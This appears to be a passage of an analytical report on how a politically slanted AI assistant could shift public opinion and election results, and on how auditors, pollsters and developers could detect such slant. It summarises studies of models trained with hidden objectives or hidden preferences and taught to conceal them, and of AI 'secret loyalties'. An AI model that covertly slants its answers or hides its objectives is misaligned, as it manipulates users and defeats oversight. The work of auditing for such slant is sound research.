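A lean of 0.10 SD probably has only a small effect on readers. By the Princeton figures, one SD is about 0.8 points on the judges' scale, so the lean is about 0.08 points. A completely one-sided answer would score 3. The one-sided search summaries moved readers by 8 points out of 100. If a completely one-sided answer does the same, and the effect is proportional to the score, a lean of 0.08 moves readers by about 0.2 points out of 100.

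By the same reasoning, a more influential slant should be easier to find. To move readers by 2 points, an answer would have to score about 0.75, or 0.9 SD, and an auditor could detect that with about 20 answers in each set. These figures are rough, because the Princeton ratings come from election questions and the effect on readers may not be proportional to the score. GPT-4o's default history summaries, for example, moved readers by 2.5 points with a lean that most people would miss. Still, an auditor who thought to test nuclear power would probably need dozens or hundreds of answers, not thousands.

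### Why tests through programming interfaces miss things

Most audits use a computer program to send questions straight to the model through an application programming interface (API), rather than through the app that the public uses. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves out the app's memory of the user, some of the app's tools and the company's standing instructions. An API test would therefore not have found the personalised slant that the Princeton audit found.

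A chatbot's app and its API can give different answers even without personalisation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both, with memory switched off. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the APIs. Neither adding the apps' presumed system prompts to the API requests nor changing the settings reliably closed the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the app, so part of the gap could come from different versions.

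Kirgis and colleagues found larger differences in conversations about conspiracy theories and delusions. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API. A second test of the same API model two months later gave the opposite result from the first.

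In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 through their APIs to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American elections, three times per election. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that when the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT refused to choose in 313 of its 1,437 answers, and Grok in 375.

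The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI replied that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*). That is a fair objection to applying the 97% to ChatGPT. But Parikh later got the apps to recommend candidates too, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. He thinks the same preferences could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

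The recommendations also depended on the test setup. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. It is unclear which of the two changes caused the refusals, but an auditor who tested only this version would have found almost no sign of Grok's preference.

Testing the apps directly is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, collecting two sets of 1,570 answers takes about two and a half days for one topic and nearly nine months for 100 topics. An auditor looking only for larger slants could collect 20 answers per set and cover the same 100 topics in just over three days.

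### When slanted answers are rare

An auditor who doesn't know which topic to test might run an automatic detector on a large, mixed collection of answers. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is slanted, and that the detector catches 90% of the slanted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. In a million answers:

- 1,000 are slanted, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are fair, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

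Only 900 of the 50,850 alerts, or 1.8%, are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 fair answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found the same problem when they tested several detectors, including AI judges, on hidden influence in model answers. Although the examples were deliberately obvious, the detectors became unreliable once answers with hidden influence were as rare as they would be in real use.

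Grouping answers by topic makes a slant much easier to detect. Suppose the auditor collects 20 answers on each of 1,000 topics, and the assistant is slanted only on nuclear power. The same detector flags about 18 of the 20 answers on nuclear power and about one of the 20 on a typical fair topic, so nuclear power stands out. This works if the detector's mistakes are scattered at random. If it wrongly flags most fair answers about abortion, that topic will stand out too, and someone will have to read the answers to find out why. The detector would also flag fewer than 18 answers if the slant were slight.

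Auditors would still miss a bias on any topic they don't test. AI Watchman, the monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, covers 421 topics drawn from more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages. It measures refusals, not slant, but auditors could test the same topics for both. Metaxa and Engler report that it detected a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel in August 2025. They mention another project that monitored models for four months and found sudden changes in answers about the 2024 presidential election.

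Monitoring of this kind is best at finding changes. If an owner slanted the nuclear answers halfway through the campaign, a weekly test of that subject would probably reveal it within a few weeks. A slant present from the first test would look normal unless the auditors had a fair baseline. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. That finding doesn't show whether the others were fair to begin with.

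Even very large audits can leave the cause of a change unclear. In a study of 16 million answers about the 2024 election, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the words models associated with the candidates changed over time, but warned that other things were happening at the same time (Fortune, 2025). Another MIT project began studying chatbots' election answers in 2026. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the project's researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias, partly because they were still developing the statistical methods.

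### What polls could show

Pollsters might notice the effect of a slant without seeing a single answer. The difficulty is its size. Suppose the slant reduces the vote for the power stations from 50% to 49.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this change between two polls, the number of people in each must be about

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{0.005^2} \approx 157{,}000$$

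| Change in the vote share | People needed in each poll |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 percentage points | 157,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only changes of about 6 percentage points or more. Even if a pollster saw support for nuclear power fall by half a percentage point, the cause could just as well be a delayed reactor in a neighbouring country or a good advertisement from an anti-nuclear group as a biased AI assistant.

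A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can do much better if it also asks what they use the assistant for. Suppose average support for nuclear power has fallen by 0.5 points out of 100, entirely because support fell by 5 points among the tenth of voters who asked the assistant about it. If opinions have an SD of 25 points and people's answers at the two interviews correlate at 0.7, the panel needs about 240 people who asked and 240 who didn't to detect the difference. A panel of 2,400 voters would contain enough of both. If support among those who asked fell by only 2 points, the panel would need nearly 15,000 voters.

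Finding the gap would not prove that the assistant caused it, because people may ask about nuclear power after they have begun to doubt it. A better comparison group is people who asked a rival assistant the same kind of question. If only the first assistant's users turned against nuclear power, its answers would be a likely cause.

An update to the assistant could provide stronger evidence. If the slant arrived with a new version on 1 March, researchers could compare how opinions changed after that date among its users and among the rival's users. They would need a survey panel that was already running and saved copies of the assistant's answers from before the update.

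Outages are a less promising way to detect the assistant's influence. If one voter in 200 would have asked about nuclear power on the day the assistant was down, and each answer would have lowered support by 4 points, the outage would raise average support by only 0.02 points. Many of those people would also ask the next day.

### What developers' own tests report

The company that runs the assistant is in a much better position than any outsider to notice a bias. Its staff can read the system prompt and the training data, and they know the date of every change. They can also test a new version on the questions people really ask about nuclear power before releasing it.

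Developers run bias tests, but the tests measure different things. OpenAI's test covers 100 topics, such as immigration and abortion, with five versions of each question, from "liberal charged" to neutral, according to KnowTechie. The Washington Post's 80% figure is compatible with OpenAI's estimate of less than 0.01%, because the newspaper asked only political questions and tested a later model.

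*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI's test mostly measures agreement with the user. A model could therefore score well and still lean one way on neutral questions. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, disputes OpenAI's finding that bias appears mainly in response to emotionally charged questions. It says it got biased answers to neutral ones, such as whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. However, it demanded a one-word answer, which forces the model to take a side.

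Companies also disagree about what an unbiased answer is. Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness" and has published its automated test for it, while OpenAI aims mainly for objectivity. An answer about raw milk that gave both sides equal space might pass Anthropic's test but fail OpenAI's. Digital Trends reports that after the Washington Post published its results, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all said they train their models to be neutral.

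### What insiders can find

A company that slants its assistant on purpose is unlikely to publish a test that reveals it, so discovery may depend on an employee or an independent evaluator with inside access. If the slant comes from an instruction in the system prompt, they can find it easily because it is written in plain language. Outsiders can sometimes find it too when a company publishes its instructions, which is how researchers traced the bias in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to a single sentence. But published instructions may be incomplete. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Convovo's researchers noticed additional, normally invisible instructions in some of their requests to Grok.

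A slant that comes from training is harder to find because it isn't written down anywhere. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much inside access helps. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when this was bad for the user. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the graders favored chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. All three teams with access to the model itself and its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

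With only four teams, differences in skill or size could explain part of this result. The researchers made the task harder by training the model to hide its objective, but easier by including documents in the training data that described the graders' preferences outright. One team found these documents with a tool for reading the model's internal activity, though a simpler search of the data would also have worked.

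In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) add evidence that access to an earlier version of a model helps auditors find hidden preferences. They gave small models a hidden preference, such as one for a brand of soft drink, and had automated auditors look for it. The auditors succeeded much more often when the researchers first used the original model to bring out the differences between the two versions. A company always has the earlier versions of its models, and an outside evaluator could ask for them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls for more research of this kind on models that covertly serve one person or government.

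In both experiments, researchers had planted something specific for the auditors to find. A slight lean against nuclear power might come from thousands of ordinary news articles and from the judgments of the people who rated the model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues say that some of their methods may work less well when a behaviour comes from so many sources. Staff may also miss the lean, because an engineer who shares it could read the assistant's answers and think they were fair.

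## An estimate of the total shift and the risk over time

A rough estimate of how far the assistant could shift public opinion multiplies four numbers:

average shift = reach × effect of one answer × discount × accumulation

The discount is the fraction of an experiment's effect that remains in daily life, where people skim answers and hear from both campaigns. Accumulation is the combined effect of all the answers a person reads, divided by the effect of a single answer.

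| Case | Reach | Effect of one answer | Discount (assumed) | Accumulation | Average shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 8% | 2.5 points | 0.3 | 1 | 0.06 points |
| Middle | 15% | 2.5 points | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.3 points |
| High | 40% | 2.5 points | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 points |

The reach figures come from American surveys with narrower and broader questions about chatbots, news and elections. The 2.5-point figure is the gap between GPT-4o's default history summaries and Wikipedia, the best measurement so far of a mild, unprompted slant. All three cases assume that all chatbot use goes to one assistant. If the leading assistant answers about 70% of questions, the middle case falls to 0.2 points.

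The discounts are guesses. The closest evidence comes from the experts Chen and colleagues consulted, whose median estimate was 14%, though one gave an estimate as high as 60%. But the experts were judging YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, which interrupt people who want to watch something else, whereas someone who types a question usually wants to read the answer. With a discount of 0.14, the middle case would be 0.09 points.

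For accumulation, the low case assumes one answer just before the vote. The middle case uses the limit of the fading model, which is about the total from three monthly answers if 14% of each effect is permanent. The high case assumes twelve monthly answers with the same permanent share. If 40% of each effect were permanent, accumulation would be 5.4 and the high case would be 5.4 points, but the ten-month follow-up makes a permanent share that large unlikely.

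### Which input matters most

Changing one input of the middle case at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range | Average shift |
|---|---|---:|
| Reach | 8% to 40% | 0.17 to 0.83 points |
| Effect of one answer | 2 to 5 points | 0.25 to 0.63 points |
| Discount | 0.3 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.63 points |
| Accumulation | 1 to 2.9 | 0.19 to 0.54 points |

Reach has the widest range of any input, but a realistic reach for a single referendum is 8% to 15%, and within that range the discount affects the estimate most. The discount also has the least evidence behind it.

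The high case is less plausible than any one of its inputs. It assumes that 40% of voters ask about nuclear power every month for a year, although many of that 40% may have asked an AI about politics only once. If 5% of voters asked monthly and the other 35% asked once, just before the vote, the shift would be 1.2 points, even with no discount.

A few errors in otherwise fair answers would shift beliefs much less. If every answer contained one error that lowered support by 0.3 points, the shift in the middle case would fall to 0.04 points. If only one answer in five contained the error, the shift would be less than 0.01 points.

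### Adding conversations between voters

None of the three cases includes people who hear the assistant's claims from someone else. Such conversations may not change average support. Suppose a user's support has fallen from 50 to 46 and she talks to a friend who is still at 50. If they meet in the middle, both end up at 48, and their average is still 48. Factual claims, such as a false cost figure, can spread without this averaging, because the user goes on believing them after she repeats them.

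Conversation multiplies the shift if the AI keeps pushing the same way while people talk, as it does in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, where it edits people's posts. In a simple network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the AI's initial bias multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

where λ is the weight people give to their original opinion and *m* is the weight that the edited post gives to what its author thought. When the edits are slight, *m* is close to 1 and the multiplier is about (1 − λ)/λ. People who give half the weight to their original opinion don't amplify the bias at all. At λ = 0.3, a value from the simulations, the multiplier is 2.3, which would raise the middle case from 0.3 to 0.7 points. The largest multiplier in the simulations, 8.9, would raise it to 2.8.

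These multipliers are probably too high for an assistant that answers questions, because people would have to keep consulting it throughout, and the accumulation factor already includes part of that repeated influence.

### How the estimate compares with Fox News

These shifts must be converted into votes before they can be compared with election results. The experiments by Lin and colleagues measured both candidate preference and stated votes. People who had talked to models on opposite sides differed by 2.9 points in candidate preference in the United States, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. Their stated votes for a given candidate differed by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the United States, 8.4 to 9.8 in Canada and 6.3 to 9.5 in Poland. Each point of preference therefore corresponded to between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points of stated votes, so converting one to one is reasonable,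 though it tends to overstate the change in votes slightly.

The middle case then moves the vote by 0.3 percentage points. Fox News moved the vote by about the same amount in the towns where it was available in 2000, according to Martin and Yurukoglu's corrected data.

The persuasion rate also looks plausible. A shift of 0.31 percentage points from 15% of voters means that the assistant changed the votes of 2.1% of its users. If half of its users already agreed, that is 4.2% of the rest. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated a rate of 3% to 8% for Fox, which corresponds to a discount between 0.36 and 0.96. The corrected data cut Fox's effect to between half and two-thirds of the original figure, so the lower half of this range is more likely. This only weakly supports the assumed discount of 0.5, because television and chatbots may persuade people differently.

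Two media estimates are larger than even the high case, at 6.3 percentage points for Fox in 2008 and 11 for *The Sun*'s coverage of the European Union. Both estimates are probably too high, and exposure also explains part of the gap. Regular readers of *The Sun* saw its hostile coverage for years, while a voter in the middle case reads a few answers.

### How the estimate compares with Prat's ceiling

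A reach of 15% corresponds to an attention share of about 3%. By Prat's formula, the assistant could then overturn a lead of at most 3.1 percentage points, even if every voter were naive. In the middle case, the assistant changes the margin by 0.6 points, well below this limit.

But the middle case is twice the 0.3 points that the formula gives when only 9% of voters are naive. That 9% comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for Fox in 2000. In a footnote, Prat instead uses an early estimate by Martin and Yurukoglu, which raises Fox's power from 1.4 to 8.7 points. Prat concludes that over 80% of voters are naive, but Prat's own formula gives about half. With half of voters naive, the assistant could overturn a lead of 1.5 points. The middle case lies between 0.3 and 1.5 points, so its difference from the 0.3 points may reflect only the disagreement between the two estimates for Fox.

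In the high case, a reach of 40% gives an attention share of 8% and a ceiling of 8.7 points on the change in the margin. The estimated change is 5.8 points, which is below the ceiling. If accumulation were 5.4 instead of 2.9, the change would be 10.8 points, which is above it. Prat's strictest version, in which some voters remember many news items, gives ceilings about twice as high and would allow a change of that size.

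### How often elections are that close

The estimated shift is far too small to change the outcome of most elections. In 2018, the average winning margin was 30.2 percentage points in the US House of Representatives and 16.8 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2018 congressional elections*. But the closest race in each chamber was decided by less than 0.2 points.

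The last House race that news organisations called in 2026 was even closer. In Minnesota's 1st District, Jake Johnson won by 317 votes out of about 325,000 (Inquisitr, *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects*, 2026). He would have lost if 159 of his voters had switched to his opponent. In the low case, a shift of 0.06 percentage points, about 195 would have switched. But control of the House did not depend on this seat, because the Democrats now have their largest majority in 36 years, according to Nir and Singer (*Morning Digest*, 2026).

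In 2024, control of the House was much closer. Republicans kept it by winning their three closest races by a combined 7,309 votes, which Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* puts at 0.005% of all votes for House candidates. That percentage understates the shift needed to overturn the majority, because an assistant with users all over the country can't concentrate its effect on three districts. If those districts had an average number of voters, their average margin was about 0.7 percentage points. Even if the three margins had been equal, flipping all three seats would have required a shift of nearly 0.4 points in each district, slightly more than the middle case.

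The shift could have changed some individual congressional races. Ellis (2025) counts 11 House races in 2024 with margins below two points, of which Republicans won six and Democrats five. If the margins were spread evenly between zero and two points, the middle case would have changed about two results, whichever party it favoured. For the high case, Ballotpedia's *Congressional elections decided by 10 percentage points or fewer, 2014 present* shows that Democrats won 26 House and Senate races by five points or less and Republicans won 17. A shift of just over 2.5 percentage points would have reversed any of these results.

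These figures may be too high for contests between parties. The 2.5-point figure comes from opinions on strikes and school curricula, and American voters' views of well-known candidates are harder to move. Even models that argued openly for Harris or Trump moved people by only about 1.4 points on average.

### The chance of changing a result

Prat provides a way to turn a change in the margin into a probability. Over 50 years of American presidential elections, the Democratic lead averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 12.1 percentage points. If leads follow a normal distribution, the chance that one is smaller than Π in either direction is

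$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Pi}{12.1}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is how Prat arrived at News Corp's 9% chance of swinging an election. It suits an owner who can support whichever side is narrowly behind. A slant with a fixed direction can only reverse narrow wins for the side it opposes, so its chance is half as large. For one national vote, that gives about 0.4% in the low case, 2% in the middle case and 18% in the high case.

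The chance of changing at least one of *n* results is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

where *p* is the chance for each.

| Number of votes | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4% | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 4% | 18% | 86% |
| 50 | 18% | 64% | over 99% |
| 100 | 33% | 87% | over 99% |

The risk grows over time as more votes take place. In the middle case, with five comparable votes a year, the chance that the assistant has changed at least one result is about 10% after one year and 33% after four. If the slant also reaches more people each year, the risk grows faster.

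If people suspected the assistant was biased but had no proof, their suspicion would slow the shift only a little. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT leaned against their party, it became at most 28% less persuasive on average, and the warning had almost no effect on two of the topics.

The table assumes that the slant affects every contest and that the results are independent. A slant against nuclear power matters in one referendum and perhaps a few local races, so it gets one chance, of about 2%, to change a result. A slant from training that touches many subjects could affect hundreds of contests. Those held on the same day aren't independent, because a national swing makes many of them close at once or none of them. This doesn't change the expected number of altered results, but it makes them more likely to occur together.

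Some elections are so close that almost anything could have changed the result. Ballotpedia's *Last year, there were 34 elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* includes a Colorado House seat that Rebecca Keltie won by three votes out of 41,279. MultiState's *Close Races*, a database of state-level elections since 2010, includes one decided by a single vote. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reports that after the 2026 elections, officials in Ohio found uncounted ballots that reversed the result of a state legislative race. Being able to change such a close result isn't very significant by itself, since bad weather can do it too. But bad weather helps different sides in different places, while a slanted assistant helps the same side every time.

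### One slanted source or many

Suppose ten assistants each answer a tenth of the public's questions, and each leans for or against nuclear power at random, all with the same strength. On average, the net slant will be a quarter as large as if one assistant answered everything, and about one time in four the slants will cancel exactly. A single dominant assistant is no more likely to lean against nuclear power than any of the ten, but if it does, there are no other assistants to offset its slant.

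This protection depends on the assistants leaning independently. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ, *N* sources are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this for AI models that answered forecasting questions. Copies of the same model had errors that correlated at 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, at 70.2%. Different models correlated at 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2.

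*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But part of the 0.77 is an artefact of defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for all three models. Two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

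*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among larger models and among models from the same company. Shared errors don't necessarily mean shared political slants, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families also expressed similar opinions on disputed topics, possibly because they learned from much of the same text.

If many models lean the same way, Prat's method would count their owners as one and add their attention shares. Four assistants with 3% each would have a combined 12%, raising the ceiling from 3.1 to 13.6 points. An owner with the opposite bias reduces the damage. Prat suggests that adding a right-wing source to left-leaning ones may leave voters better off.

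It is unclear whether shared errors have already spread to people. Spiro studied 179 forecasting questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved in the direction the models would have predicted, but their movement towards the true outcome explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also experts who were more accurate than the models, and people who know little about reactors may be more willing to believe an assistant.

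Relying on a single source isn't always worse than relying on several. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the case where every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, and warn against condemning it by a quick analogy with farms that grow only one crop. A single assistant is easier to audit than ten, and one correction fixes the answers for everyone. Concentration may therefore help if auditors can find the slant and make the company remove it, but otherwise it raises the chance of a large shift in one direction.

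### Slant towards each user's own side

Personalised slant mostly cancels out in the national average. In the audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT's memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. If 55% of users supported one party and 45% the other, the average answer would lean only 0.01 SD towards the larger party.

Personalisation can also remove an existing lean. An Ohio Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to support for the Senate. The answer scored −1.5 (leaning Democratic) without memory and 0 with it.

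Such slant could still push the two sides apart. When people discussed policies with ordinary models in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the standard deviation of their opinions on American politics rose by about 1 point out of 100. It fell by slightly more than 1 point in the earlier citizens' meetings on the same proposals. The models may not have caused the rise, because it was not clearly different from the change in the group that talked about travel.

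### What accurate answers are worth

An estimate of harm should also count what people learn from the assistant. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants judged factual claims before and after seeing answers from an AI that was always correct. The share they got right rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. If a wrong answer lowers accuracy as much as a correct one raises it, an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers would still raise accuracy by 0.95 × 16.7 − 0.05 × 16.7, or about 15 percentage points.

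People may be able to get much of this benefit without the assistant. In the British trials, people learned about as much from a search engine as from a chatbot. A mostly accurate assistant is a large improvement over having no information, but it may offer little benefit over an ordinary search to weigh against the effect of a slant.

People also follow an AI when there is no correct answer. In the same study, agreement with the AI on questions of opinion rose from 50.0% to 65.2%, almost as much as on questions of fact. An assistant that teaches people a lot about reactors could therefore also move them toward its position on whether to build them.

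Accurate answers move some voters towards the power stations and others away from them, because some overestimate what reactors cost and others underestimate it, whereas a slant moves its users in one direction. In the middle case, the assistant could correct 19 mistaken beliefs for every one it caused and still reduce the vote for the power stations by 0.3 percentage points.
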